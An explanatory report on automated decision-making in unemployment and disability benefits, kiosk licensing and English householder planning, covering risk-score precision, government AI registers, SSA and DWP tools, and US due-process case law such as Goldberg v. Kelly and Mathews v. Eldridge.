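# Algorithmic risk assessment in zoning, licensing and social security claims: accountability, due process and the evidence from deployed systems

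## How governments automate decisions on claims, licences and permits

Public authorities decide who receives unemployment benefit, who may run a kiosk on a public square and who may build an extension to a house. They make very large numbers of these decisions and have used software to help for decades. Early systems stored files and calculated payments. Later ones also selected files for inspection, and some current systems read an application, compare it with the rules and draft the official's report.

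An *automated decision* is a decision on a person's claim or application that software makes or largely determines. A *claimant* is a person who seeks or receives a benefit, and an *applicant* is a person who seeks a licence or permit, or whose firm does.

Authorities automate decisions largely because manual processing is slow and error-prone. US states paid 97 percent of unemployment claims on time before the Covid-19 pandemic but fewer than 60 percent once applications surged (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024, *The Spectrum of AI Integration*). In SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, nearly half of denials in 2022 were wrong or lacked proper notice. Automated systems have also failed, including one in Michigan that falsely accused thousands of unemployment claimants of fraud.

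### A claim for unemployment benefit

A worker in the United States who loses a job can claim unemployment benefits from the state agency. An adjudicator, the official who decides the claim, mainly checks whether the claimant earned enough to qualify and whether they left the job through no fault of their own, for instance because of a layoff or to care for a sick relative. The earnings check is arithmetic on wage records, but the reason for leaving is a question of fact that the worker and the former employer may disagree about. The agency sends a written notice of the decision, which the claimant can appeal at a hearing.

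Governments can use software at almost any stage of a decision. At intake, it can turn scanned forms into text, gather documents into one file and translate or summarise them. Before anyone looks at the merits, it can group similar cases so that adjudicators take them in a sensible order, or flag a claim as suspected fraud. It can then propose an outcome for the adjudicator to review, or decide the claim without human review. It can also check an adjudicator's draft decision for errors.

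Martin and colleagues rank these uses by their probable influence on the outcome, from text recognition near the bottom to full automation at the top, and argue that safeguards should rise with that influence. A single set of duties for all "AI in benefits" would burden text recognition as heavily as fraud flagging. The ranking rests on judgement rather than measurement, and its upper half is open to dispute. They place a fraud flag below a draft decision, but a flag that stops a payment while nobody investigates could easily do more harm than a draft that an adjudicator reads with care.

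### A licence for a kiosk

Automated licensing is much less documented, and lawyers often reason about it from invented cases. Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* (2026), discusses one in which a Ms Tramp asks a local authority for a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. The authority considers the character and needs of the area where the kiosk would stand, and checks whether she meets professional standards and some objective requirements. An AI programme returns an opinion on the application. The authority refuses the licence, and Ms Tramp can seek a review within the administration or go to court.

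Formally, the software only advises officials. Conticelli worries that its advice may end up shaping the outcome, and how much it does depends on the officials. If they always follow the advice, the software has largely determined the outcome, and the decision is automated even if an official signs it.

### A permit for a house extension

In England, a homeowner who needs planning permission for an extension or a loft conversion sends a "householder application" to the local council. The government's June 2026 press release, *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, gives a figure of around 350,000 planning applications a year, nearly 70 percent of them from householders. MHCLG Digital's *Data-driven development management* (2026), from the ministry responsible for planning, gives a total above 500,000, so the two figures probably cover different things.

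The council first validates the application by checking that nothing is missing. Wandsworth Council's *After you make a planning application* lists the usual faults: no fee, no scale bar on the drawings, the wrong form, an incorrect address. The applicant has two months to correct them. In pilots of two conventional programs, PlanX and BOPS, councils spent 40 percent less time validating and assessing householder applications, according to MHCLG Digital's *A year of transforming England's planning system* (2025). Planning Portal, the national website for submitting applications, planned to add AI to validation during 2026, according to its *Planning news* (2025).

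The council then writes to the neighbours. Oxford City Council gives them three weeks to object to or support the application, and Central Bedfordshire Council gives them 21 to 28 days, according to its *Stages of a planning application*.

Next, a planning officer compares the proposal with the development plan (the council's adopted policies on building) and any other "material considerations", the legal term for matters relevant to a planning decision. East Cambridgeshire District Council's *Material planning considerations* includes neighbours' loss of light and privacy, noise, trees, highway safety and design. The officer then writes a report recommending approval or refusal.

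Since May 2026, planners in Barnet, Camden and Dorset have tested a tool from Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and the British firm Faculty. According to *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning* (Larter and Thacker, 2026), it extracts site data and marks gaps, finds the relevant policies and pre-assesses compliance with a citation for each, summarises the neighbours' letters, and drafts the report with reasons and proposed conditions. It also recommends acceptance, acceptance with conditions or refusal, according to Faculty's *How we're building AI to help fix the English planning system* (Maltby and Leow, 2026). The officer can amend or overrule the recommendation. The power to replace the software's result with a different one is called an *override*. Google DeepMind now calls the tool PlanAssist (Larter and Thacker, 2026, *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*), and the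 government is extending it to 12 more councils, according to GadgetBond's *UK rolls out Google DeepMind's PlanAssist AI for housing decisions* (2026).

The council has eight weeks to decide. If it refuses, its notice must state the full reasons and name the policies behind them; an approval notice need not give reasons. The council must also notify adjoining owners and occupiers who commented. These rules appear in the government's guidance, *Determining a planning application*. A homeowner who thinks the refusal contradicts the council's own plan or policy can appeal to the Planning Inspectorate, a national body (*Appeal against a householder planning decision*). The Planning Portal gives a limit of 12 weeks from the decision. Neighbours cannot appeal against any planning decision (North Somerset Council, *The application process*).

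### Four functions of the software

A *rule engine* applies fixed, written conditions to the data in a file, such as dates, wages and household details, and returns a yes or no, a sum to pay or a sum to recover. Often the system then issues the payment or refusal without any action by an official. Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, has long used two such calculators, ADEX and MultiCal, to work out debts. Carney (2023), in *The Automated Welfare State*, describes the print-outs as hard to follow and full of acronyms, because the designers had data-entry staff in mind rather than the people who owe the money. Internal reviewers, short of time, often concentrate on basic questions, such as whether the claimant is part of a couple, and can miss subtler keying mistakes. The great merit of a rule engine is that it treats identical files identically, but this also means that one wrong rule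 produces the same error in every file it covers.

A *risk score* is a number that estimates how likely a file is to contain an error, fraud or a breach. A formula, either written by hand or fitted to past cases, calculates the score from details of the claim and the claimant. Staff set a cut-off, and investigators examine the files that score above it. France's family-benefits agency, for example, uses a risk score to select households for checks.

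How useful the score is depends heavily on how common the problem is. Suppose an agency holds 10,000 files and 2 percent of them really contain the problem. That share is the *base rate*. Suppose the score flags 80 percent of the 200 bad files and 5 percent of the 9,800 sound ones. Investigators then receive 160 files with a problem and 490 without. Each of the 490 is a *false positive*, a file that carries a flag for a problem it does not have. The *precision*, the share of flagged files that really contain the problem, is 160 out of 650, or about 25 percent. With a base rate of 10 percent, the same score would flag 800 bad files and 450 sound ones, and precision would rise to 64 percent. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of bad files that the score flags and *f* the share of sound files that it flags:

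precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If a vendor says a score catches 80 percent of fraud, an agency still does not know how many honest claimants the score will flag for investigation. The harm to those claimants depends on what the agency does next, since suspending a payment harms them far more than checking a payslip again.

Other software classifies people's needs to set how much support they get. It converts questionnaire answers or assessment results into a band or a budget, and a caseworker or contractor provides the support allowed. Australia's Job Seeker Classification Instrument uses a statistical formula to sort unemployed people into bands by their risk of long-term unemployment. Carney notes that Australian caseworkers have little scope to change the band, whereas caseworkers in Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia make the final decision. A comparable Flemish tool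 wrongly classified jobseekers born abroad as high-risk 2.6 times as often as other jobseekers. Whether this harms them depends on what the classification leads to, which may be voluntary training or a compulsory work programme.

Some classifications directly determine how much funding a person receives. Australia's disability insurance agency proposed using people's scores on tests of daily functioning to assign them one of 400 template budgets. Critics called this "robo-planning", and the agency shelved the plan in July 2021. Australia has since adopted a tool that classifies older people's care needs.

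Document tools read forms, drawings, letters and policy texts and check them against requirements. They produce a list of missing items, or a finding on each requirement with a pointer to the relevant passage. An intake clerk or planner acts on the results, and sometimes the applicant does so before filing. *Could AI Make City Planning More Efficient?* (Walker, 2024) describes early versions. Honolulu used a bot for part of its intake checklist, and the wait for a reviewer fell from six months to two or three days, though the city had streamlined the process at the same time. Kelowna, British Columbia, gave applicants a chatbot that answers zoning questions. Burlington, Ontario, tested its plan-checking software on old applications with known outcomes, and Seattle has since run a permit pilot.

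One product can combine several functions. PlanAssist reads documents and also recommends approval or refusal, which amounts to what Martin and colleagues call a preliminary decision, near the top of their ranking.

### Why "risk assessment" is a loose label

Only the risk score estimates the chance that something is wrong with a file, although officials, journalists and campaigners often call all of these tools "algorithmic risk assessment". The jobseeker instrument predicts a person's need for help, a document tool finds omissions such as a missing scale bar, and a rule engine calculates a result from set rules.

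Labelling a rule engine as risk assessment leads people to apply the wrong tests. To evaluate a risk score, it is useful to know its precision, the base rate and the cases its designers fitted it to. A rule engine has no model to inspect for bias, so evaluating it means comparing the rule with the statute and checking that the data suit the purpose. Carney borrows from the scholar Henman a ranking of techniques by danger, with pattern recognition lowest, sorting people into categories higher and prediction highest. The ranking is a reasonable first guess about technical risk but a poor guide to actual damage. Australia's Robodebt scheme made no predictions, yet it did damage by spreading a year's income evenly over its fortnights and billing claimants for the supposed overpayments.

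### Entitlement and discretion

An *entitlement* is a benefit or permission that the law requires the authority to grant to anyone who meets stated conditions. *Discretion* is the freedom the law gives an official to weigh circumstances and choose among lawful outcomes. Unemployment benefit is mostly an entitlement, while the kiosk licence and the house extension involve a good deal of discretion. Under English planning guidance, the courts decide whether a consideration is material, but the council decides how much weight to give it, and the courts intervene only if the result is unreasonable. Two officers could agree on every measurement of an extension and lawfully disagree about whether the loss of light next door is bad enough to refuse permission.

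The line between rule-based and discretionary decisions is not clear-cut. Deciding whether a worker left a job through no fault of their own takes judgement, and Conticelli observes that a limited budget can constrain a grant whose criteria look fixed. By contrast, many US cities must issue a permit to any project that meets every zoning rule. The distinction still affects which software is lawful. Carney warns that automating a discretionary decision may mean the official has failed to exercise discretion at all.

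Zoning and licensing decisions also involve more people than benefit claims. A benefit claim mainly concerns the claimant and the agency, though unemployment cases sometimes involve the former employer. A house extension affects the neighbours, and the law limits which of their objections count. An officer may consider their loss of privacy but not the fall in the value of their house, and the number of objectors is no ground for refusal, so someone has to read what the letters say. Maltby and Leow report that AI tools now generate many of these objections and that officers receive more than ever, which makes automatic summaries attractive. But if a summary omits a neighbour's valid objection, the neighbour cannot appeal.

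Evidence about benefits therefore applies only partly to permits. Precision and false positives can be measured only if someone can later establish the right answer, such as whether the claimant earned the money. Where officers may lawfully reach different decisions, a tool's agreement with past decisions shows only that its decisions resemble those of past officers. Errors also come to light differently, because refused applicants can appeal, which leaves a record of wrongful refusals, while a wrongly approved extension may leave none.

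### Who decided, and who answers for it

For any of these systems, lawyers and auditors mostly want to know who made the decision, for what reasons, who can correct it, and who is responsible for errors.

It can be hard to find out who made a decision. In another of Conticelli's invented cases, based on real events in the Netherlands, a restaurant owner applies online for a pandemic bonus and reaches a page saying she is ineligible. When she asks the office, staff tell her that the page was the formal refusal. In English planning, an officer signs the decision, which settles who is legally responsible. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) promises that officers will still balance the competing considerations, but a signature doesn't show whether they did. How often officers depart from the software's draft is some evidence of that.

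A *statement of reasons* is the explanation an authority must give of the facts and rules behind its decision. The refused homeowner receives one, though the restaurant owner did not. A risk score fits badly into such a statement because it helps an investigator decide where to look but is not a fact about the claimant's conduct. PlanAssist's developers say it records its work at every step, which should help anyone who later checks it, but the council still has to give its own reasons.

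Whether people can correct mistakes depends on ordinary things, such as whether a form allows changes. The restaurant owner could not edit or resubmit her application, so a clerical slip might have cost her the bonus. Carney contrasts Australian practice with a Swedish student welfare programme in which case officers explained the figures to people and let them correct wrong data immediately.

When several bodies build and use a system, they share responsibility for its errors. The English ministry pays for the planning tool under an £8.2 million contract, three companies develop it, and a council issues each decision. A homeowner whose refusal rests on a misread policy appeals against the council, which did not write the software and may be unable to explain it. An *audit* can trace such faults by using a deployed system's data, code or outputs to test what errors it makes and how they are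 distributed. Outsiders may not get access to this material, and Conticelli finds that legal systems differ on how to weigh transparency against a private developer's intellectual property. An agency can always examine its own outputs, and Martin and colleagues recommend that it regularly set aside a random sample and check it by hand. Without this check, an agency learns about its mistakes mainly from people who appeal.

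## What official registers and parliamentary answers show is in use

Outsiders can seldom audit an agency's software, but several governments now publish descriptions of the systems they run. How much a claimant or applicant can learn from these descriptions depends largely on which software must be listed and which authorities have to report.

### Registers in four countries

The Netherlands opened a public algorithm register in December 2022. Ministries, agencies and municipalities enter their own systems, including simple rule-based ones. Registration began as voluntary, so a system missing from the register may still be in use.

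Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before putting a system into service, and to publish the result. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, and at the upper two a person must make the final decision. The directive also covers rule engines. It does not bind the provinces, which run most social assistance, or the cities, which issue building permits.

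British central government departments have had to publish records of their algorithmic tools since February 2024. An opinion article, Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once*, counted only 47 records in early 2025, more than half of them published since that January. The requirement does not cover councils, which decide planning applications. One record describes a medical matching tool used by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits. The tool is used for Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits their work, and an official reviews each case after it suggests a match. In its risk assessment, the department concedes that officials might simply accept the suggestion, which would make their review less meaningful, and a claimant preparing an appeal would want to know about that risk.

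The United States has the most detailed published rules. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires every federal agency outside the Defense Department and the intelligence services to list its uses of AI each year, including those in development, on trial or recently retired. Agencies can leave out most basic and applied research, and can report twenty common office uses in bulk, such as summarising long reports and writing first drafts. They may withhold an entry where the law allows, for example under an exemption from freedom-of-information rules, but not to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment.

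Any use that an agency classes as "high-impact" needs its own entry. Software that summarises a claimant's medical file could get a full entry or be covered only by a general line about summaries, depending on how the agency judges its influence. Rule engines are a bigger gap, because the US rules cover only AI and the government's definition of AI excludes them. An American version of Robodebt's income averaging would probably not have appeared in the inventory.

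### What the US counts can and cannot tell

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of the US government's own file, counts 3,611 uses for 2025. Agencies assigned 56 of them, about 1.6 percent, to benefits processing. The true number is probably higher, because agencies left the topic blank for many entries and could file a benefits tool under "service delivery". The tally shows no topic for land use or licences, which is unsurprising because cities and counties issue nearly all American building permits.

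Growth in the inventory is a poor guide to growth in use. The total rose by nearly 70 percent in a year, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, but NASA's entries alone rose from 18 to 425. A spokeswoman attributed NASA's increase to changed reporting requirements, not to any major change in what the agency does.

The high-impact label matters more to claimants, because it obliges an agency to test the system, assess its effects and monitor it. Agencies gave the label to 445 uses and put another 110 in a new category for uses presumed to be high-impact but found not to be. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying that the software was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thinks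 it would be much easier to ask whether the software is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test suits benefits better, since software rarely refuses a claim without an official's involvement. Several agencies also removed the label from some uses around April 2026, the deadline for making high-impact systems comply or switching them off. Some of those changes may have been justified, but the inventory contains little information that would let readers check.

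The agency answered the question about appeals for 128 of its 445 high-impact uses. It has an established appeal process for 16 of them and is working on one for 78. For the other 34 it calls the question inapplicable, in some cases because the law precludes an appeal. OMB requires an answer only for fully deployed systems, and many of the 317 uses without one are probably still in development or on trial. AI Analytics presents 16 out of 445 as the most telling figure in the file, but the share among uses with an answer is one in eight, which is still low.

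### The Social Security Administration's disability tools

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays two disability benefits, one for people with a sufficient work record and one for people with very low incomes and few assets. It receives about 2.2 million disability claims a year. State offices make the initial decision. Claimants they refuse can ask for reconsideration, then for a hearing before an administrative law judge, and then for review by SSA's Appeals Council.

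In an inventory from around January 2024, SSA (2024) described 14 uses of AI. Some only read handwriting or find duplicate pages. These are the ones most likely to affect a claimant:

| Stage | Tool | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) | Scores new claims and moves likely approvals with readily available evidence up the queue |
| Application | Anomalous iClaim model | Picks out high-risk online claims for staff to check before anyone decides them |
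| Initial decision, reconsideration | IMAGEN | Searches medical records and shows the examiner relevant passages |
| Quality review | Pre-effectuation and targeted denial models | Select the decisions most likely to be wrong for a second look |
| Hearing | PATH | Finds appeals likely to succeed and sends them to a judge or senior adjudicator for priority review |
| Hearing, Appeals Council | Insight | Checks the text of decisions for possible errors and inconsistencies |
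| After an award | Continuing disability review model | Selects people whose health has probably improved for a fresh review |
| After an award | Redetermination model | Selects low-income recipients with the largest expected overpayments for a check |

QDD and PATH work in the claimant's favour, since a high score moves a claim closer to approval and a low one leaves it in the ordinary queue. The iClaim, continuing review and redetermination models are closer to the risk scores described earlier, because a high score leads to a check. SSA describes each tool in a short paragraph that omits its precision, cut-off and base rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many honest applicants the iClaim model delays.

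The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits* (2025) gives the fullest outside account. The task force included disability advocates, union representatives, a former SSA official and Microsoft staff. They met SSA officials and interviewed experts but did not test the tools, so their report is better evidence of how the tools fit into the process than of how well they work.

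Abt Associates, a contractor SSA had hired to look for bias in QDD, found that the fast-tracked cases were mostly cancers and that Black and Hispanic people were underrepresented among them. It did not settle whether the model was biased, which is hard to do partly because SSA has not collected data on race and ethnicity for decades. The task force reasons that because disability benefits are an entitlement, a quick approval for one person does not take money from another, but that fast-tracking does harm if everyone else waits longer. It worries most about people with mental illness, whose cases suit the software less well, and people with thin medical records, and wants SSA to spend any staff time the software saves on them. These people could not appeal being left out of the fast track, because SSA has not refused their claims.

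If IMAGEN highlights only evidence that supports an approval, an examiner who sees no highlights in a file may conclude that the claim is weak, even though the software made no finding against it. Limiting a tool to favourable evidence therefore doesn't stop it from contributing to refusals. Nobody knows how often examiners make this inference. The National Academy of Social Insurance task force also expects examiners to grow less vigilant over time, especially with a backlog to clear, so a trial in the first few months could miss the effect.

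The task force recommends that SSA never use AI as the ultimate authority for denying benefits, that people keep making the decisions, and that the tools reduce existing bias rather than merely avoid adding to it. It also wants outside oversight and independent evaluation. Its most practical proposal is to use the software to find claims that will eventually succeed. It estimates that 48 percent of appealed initial denials end in approval, often after a long wait, and better software might find some of those claims at the start. The 48 percent is not an error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and their health may worsen or their evidence improve before a judge hears the case.

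More recent figures are limited. AI Analytics counts 33 SSA uses in the 2025 inventory, nine of them high-impact. The total is more than double the 2024 list, but it includes projects in development, on trial and retired, so the number of working tools may not have grown as much. It is also unclear which tools the "principal basis" test should cover. QDD reorders a queue, IMAGEN finds passages and Insight comments on a judge's decision, so SSA could argue that none of them is the principal basis for anything. The Biden administration's memorandum on "rights-impacting" AI, which the task force quotes, used the same phrase, so the problem predates the "high-impact" label.

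SSA's current web page, *Super intelligence at Social Security*, links to the inventory and uses "super intelligence" where the agency used to write "artificial intelligence". SSA says there that it has used the technology for more than 20 years, so the new term evidently covers its older predictive models too.

The backlog of initial claims at state offices fell from over 1.26 million in June 2024 to 831,000 in February 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Legal Aid Network's *Social Security Administration Brings Medical Continuing Disability Reviews In-House* (2026). A federal technology fund is paying to improve IMAGEN, but no published figure separates the software's contribution to this decline from that of changes in staffing and procedure. SSA has also taken over medical reviews of existing beneficiaries from the states, which should free state examiners for new claims whatever software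 they use.

### Two British statements about one benefit

On 9 October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked DWP how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and how the results differed by legally protected characteristics such as age, race and disability. Lilian Greenwood replied for the department on 22 October that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). She gave none of the figures, but described other measures against fraud. These included the Targeted Case Review, in which staff check claims at risk of being incorrect for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes or out of work.

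In November the permanent secretary of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), its most senior civil servant, told MPs about a limited live test of a model that helps to choose Universal Credit claims for review. The department says staff will make all the decisions (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026).

Both statements can be true because a review is not a fraud investigation. A reviewer checks whether the payment is right, and any error may be the result of the claimant misreading a form or the department making a mistake. A reviewer who suspects dishonesty can refer the case to investigators, so the model may lead to an investigation without ever referring a claim "directly". The department might also distinguish a limited test from "use", or the test might have started after Greenwood replied.

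Spencer had asked about "investigation", and the answer narrowed the question by adding "directly" and "fraud". Even the narrower answer is hard to reconcile with an older model that scores requests for Universal Credit advances, early payments that new claimants can request and later repay. In 2025 the department told Parliament that this was its only machine-learning model deployed at scale in live service. The department's own fairness assessment, quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, discusses claimants' likelihood of "being referred by the model". Unless DWP has since withdrawn the model, Greenwood's answer is accurate only because staff examine each case the model flags before anyone opens a fraud investigation. An MP who wants the numbers would do better to ask how many claims a model has selected for any kind of check.

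Before the new test, Peter Schofield, then permanent secretary, told MPs that the department was developing models to detect undeclared partners, self-employment and capital, according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. He added that publishing too much could help fraudsters, and the department gave a similar reason for withholding the results of its trials on advances. That is a fair reason to keep a cut-off or a list of variables secret, although the code of France's family-benefits score is public. But it is a weak reason to withhold how many claims a model selected and how many turned out to be wrong, since neither number would help anyone avoid selection.

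After criticism from the Commons Public Accounts Committee, DWP agreed to publish analysis of bias in its automated systems. It could fully test the advances model only for age, so it could not have answered much of Spencer's question about protected characteristics anyway. DWP says the model is about three times better than a control group at identifying high-risk advances. If the control group was a random sample, the share of flagged advances that are high-risk is three times the share among all advances. That means 6 percent if 2 percent of all advances are high-risk, and 60 percent if 20 percent are. Staff would check about 16 honest people for each bad request they caught in the first case, and fewer than one in the second.

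A claimant who receives a review letter could learn from the October answer only that no model sends claims straight to fraud investigators. She could learn from the November statement that software may have helped pick her claim and that a member of staff will decide what happens to it. She still would not know whether her claim was part of the test, which details raised its score, or how often the model picks claims that turn out to be correct.

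## What due process asks of an automated decision

A claimant whose payments are about to stop needs to know what the agency thinks is wrong and to have a chance to answer, not just to know that the agency uses software. The US Constitution protects the right to such an explanation and a reply. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government, and the Fourteenth forbids the states, from taking a person's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". Courts have developed rules for fair procedure from those words, mostly with human officials in mind.

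### A hearing before the payments stop

In the late 1960s, New York City could end a person's welfare payments after a caseworker discussed doubts about eligibility with the recipient, a supervisor agreed, and a letter gave reasons and seven days' notice. The recipient could reply in writing to a more senior official but could not speak to that official or question witnesses. A full hearing came only after the payments stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this was too late. Welfare was a statutory entitlement, and an eligible person who wrongly lost it could be left without "the very means by which to live" during the dispute.

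Under the ruling, the agency must first hold an informal hearing. It must give the recipient its reasons in good time and let her speak, bring a lawyer and question the witnesses against her. An impartial official who took no part in the original decision must decide the case on the law and the evidence presented at the hearing, and give reasons for the decision.

If an agency stops payments because of a risk score, these rules seem to require it either to present the score as evidence and let the recipient dispute it, or to prove its case without the score. But if the score only led an investigator to the recipient's file, and the investigator found undeclared wages there, the agency can rely on the wages. The recipient then has little ground under *Goldberg* for asking why the agency chose her.

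The justices also objected to written replies because many recipients could not write well, and because a letter does not let people adapt their argument to whatever seems to worry the official. An online form with fixed fields restricts claimants further, since they can answer only the questions its designers expected.

### Weighing the cost of another safeguard

Six years later the Court refused to extend this right to disability insurance. A worker named Eldridge had received benefits since 1968 for anxiety and back trouble. In 1972 his state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote that his disability had ended. He disputed one point by letter, and the payments stopped. He sued, arguing that the agency owed him a hearing first. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the majority ruled against him and set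 out three factors that courts still use:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The majority in Mathews v. Eldridge thought a disabled worker would usually need the money less than a welfare recipient, because eligibility did not depend on poverty. It also thought that medical reports could be judged on paper, and that hearings would cost money that might otherwise go to deserving claimants. Justice Brennan, dissenting, called the first point speculative and noted that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and were all sleeping in one bed.

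The majority wrote in the opinion that the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions" should shape procedure. An agency can use this to defend software with a low average error rate even if the software fails badly for a small group.

### A worked example

Suppose software decides claims, and an agency is considering whether an official should check each decision. A check costs 40 and halves the number of wrong denials. Each wrong denial costs the claimant 1,200. If *e* is the share of files that end in a wrong denial, then

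value of a check = *e* × 0.5 × 1,200 = 600*e*

At an error rate of 10 percent, a check that costs 40 per file is worth 60, so the safeguard passes. At 4 percent, the check is worth only 24 and the safeguard fails. The break-even rate is 40/600, or about 6.7 percent.

Now suppose the 4 percent is an average. One file in five belongs to a subgroup, perhaps people with irregular earnings, for whom the error rate is 15 percent. The rate for everyone else must then be 1.25 percent. For 10,000 files:

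| Files the official checks | Wrong denials without checks | Wrong denials prevented | Value to claimants | Cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 400 | 200 | 240,000 | 400,000 |
| The subgroup (2,000) | 300 | 150 | 180,000 | 80,000 |
| Everyone else (8,000) | 100 | 50 | 60,000 | 320,000 |

A check is worth 90 per file in the subgroup, more than twice its cost. An agency that knows only the average would reject the check for everyone and leave 150 people without money that it would have saved. The agency can avoid this only if it measures errors by group, which requires data on the groups. If the subgroup is racial, giving it different procedures would also raise questions under discrimination law.

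The choice of error rate can also decide the result. In *Mathews* the parties offered figures from 3.3 percent to 58.6 percent. The higher figure was the reversal rate for decisions that people appealed after a first review by the agency. The lower figure was the share of all terminations reversed after that review. Including the agency's corrections on first review raised it to 12.2 percent. In the invented example, a check is worth about 20 at an error rate of 3.3 percent and about 73 at 12.2 percent. All three error rates come from appeals, so they miss people who lost their benefits wrongly and gave up.

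The U.S. Supreme Court made no such calculation. It treated the reversal rates as relevant but not controlling, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal. The loss also varies by household, since one family can cover a delayed payment of 1,200 from savings while another may lose its home. The assumption that a check halves the errors is generous too, and experiments on human review, covered in a later section, give reason to doubt it.

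### Rules for everyone and decisions about one person

Two older cases about property in Denver show when due process requires a hearing. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city charged landowners for paving a street, based on how much each owner's land benefited. The Supreme Court held that the owners had a right to argue their case in person and, if necessary, to offer proof. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Court held that owners had no right to a hearing when Colorado raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent. Justice Holmes reasoned that when a rule applies to so many people, they cannot all have a direct voice, and are protected instead by their power over those who make the rule.

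A rule engine falls on both sides of this line. Its conditions apply to everyone, as the Denver valuation did, but it applies them to one claimant's wages and produces a decision about her. If she says that the wage record belongs to someone else, she is in the position of the *Londoner* landowners. If she objects to spreading annual income evenly over fortnights, as Australia's Robodebt did, she is challenging a general rule, which a hearing officer may have no power to change.

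American agencies normally have to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the main ones before a binding rule takes effect. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argued that programmers make rules without any of these steps. To turn a statute into code, they have to decide what vague words cover and what happens when data are missing, and some of those choices change the policy. She described a Colorado benefits system into which programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules. People affected by such a rule had no chance to comment on it, and their hearings dealt with individual files.

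Her argument is strongest where the statute leaves a gap. Code that contradicts the statute is already unlawful, and public comment could not make it lawful. If the code only spells out what the statute plainly means, an agency can reply that American law exempts interpretive rules from the comment procedure. But a statute may not say whether a missing payslip counts as zero income, so the programmer's choice decides who gets paid. The cut-off for a risk score is a similar choice, since lowering it sends more honest claimants for investigation. Few members of the public could comment usefully on source code, but they could comment on a cut-off, or on a list of typical households and the payment the software would calculate for each.

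### Why a first application gets less protection

Eldridge and the plaintiffs in *Goldberg* were already receiving benefits. The constitutional right depends on having "property", which *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a case about a university teacher on a one-year contract, defined as a legitimate claim of entitlement, more than a need or a hope. The Social Security Administration's staff manual page *Due Process* (2010) accordingly describes the protected interest as one in "continuing to receive" benefits.

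The Supreme Court has left open whether first-time applicants for a benefit have a property interest protected by due process. Several federal appeals courts have held that they do if the law requires payment to everyone who qualifies. Statutes provide much of the same protection for benefit claims. For example, people refused disability benefits have a statutory right to a hearing, whether or not the Constitution requires one.

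Permits and licences depend more on discretion. An applicant whose plans meet every zoning rule, in a city that must then issue the permit, has a fair argument that the permit is already an entitlement. Someone who wants an exception from the rules, or a new kiosk on a public square, usually has only a hope of approval, because the authority may lawfully refuse. An existing licence holder has a much stronger claim. In 1971 the Court required a hearing before a state suspended a driver's licence, a ruling the majority later cited in *Mathews*. So if the same software recommended refusing a new kiosk and closing a licensed one, only the second trader would have a strong constitutional claim.

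This gives governments a reason to screen people most strictly when they first apply. Justice Black predicted in his *Goldberg* dissent that if officials could not easily remove people from the welfare rolls, they would investigate exhaustively before adding anyone, and many eligible people would wait in poverty or never receive aid. In 1970 such investigations were slow and expensive. A risk score lets agencies select new applications for investigation at little expense, when applicants have the least constitutional protection.

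### Evaluation as a form of due process

*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agency probably violates the Constitution if it adopts untested AI that meaningfully affects benefits. The second *Mathews* factor is the risk of error, and an agency that has never measured its errors cannot weigh that risk. Individual appeals do not replace this measurement, because they seldom improve accuracy across the whole system. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued similarly in 1974 that quality control should be part of due process.

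They want agencies to compare the software with the staff it assists or replaces, to test it more rigorously where it has more influence, and to keep testing after launch. Their model is the telephone help line of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Congress's auditors began checking the help line's answers in the 1970s, and the IRS built its own system of test calls in 1988. In 2023 the IRS reported that just over 90 percent of its answers on tax law were correct. In a 1989 pilot, a program that guided staff through questions seemed to improve accuracy by 21 percent, but the auditors found that the IRS had not considered whether staff used it properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused further funding until the IRS had done more tests. An agency could make the same mistake by testing software without the people who use it.

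Ho and colleagues concede that no existing law explicitly imposes this duty. They also warn that if only new software must be tested, an agency could avoid the expense by keeping a worse manual process. They propose relying more on monitoring after launch and setting lighter requirements for small pilots with good safeguards. This seems sensible as policy, but the constitutional argument is weaker. In *Mathews*, the Court approved the government's procedure although the parties still disputed its error rate, and remarked that bare statistics rarely give a satisfactory measure of fairness.

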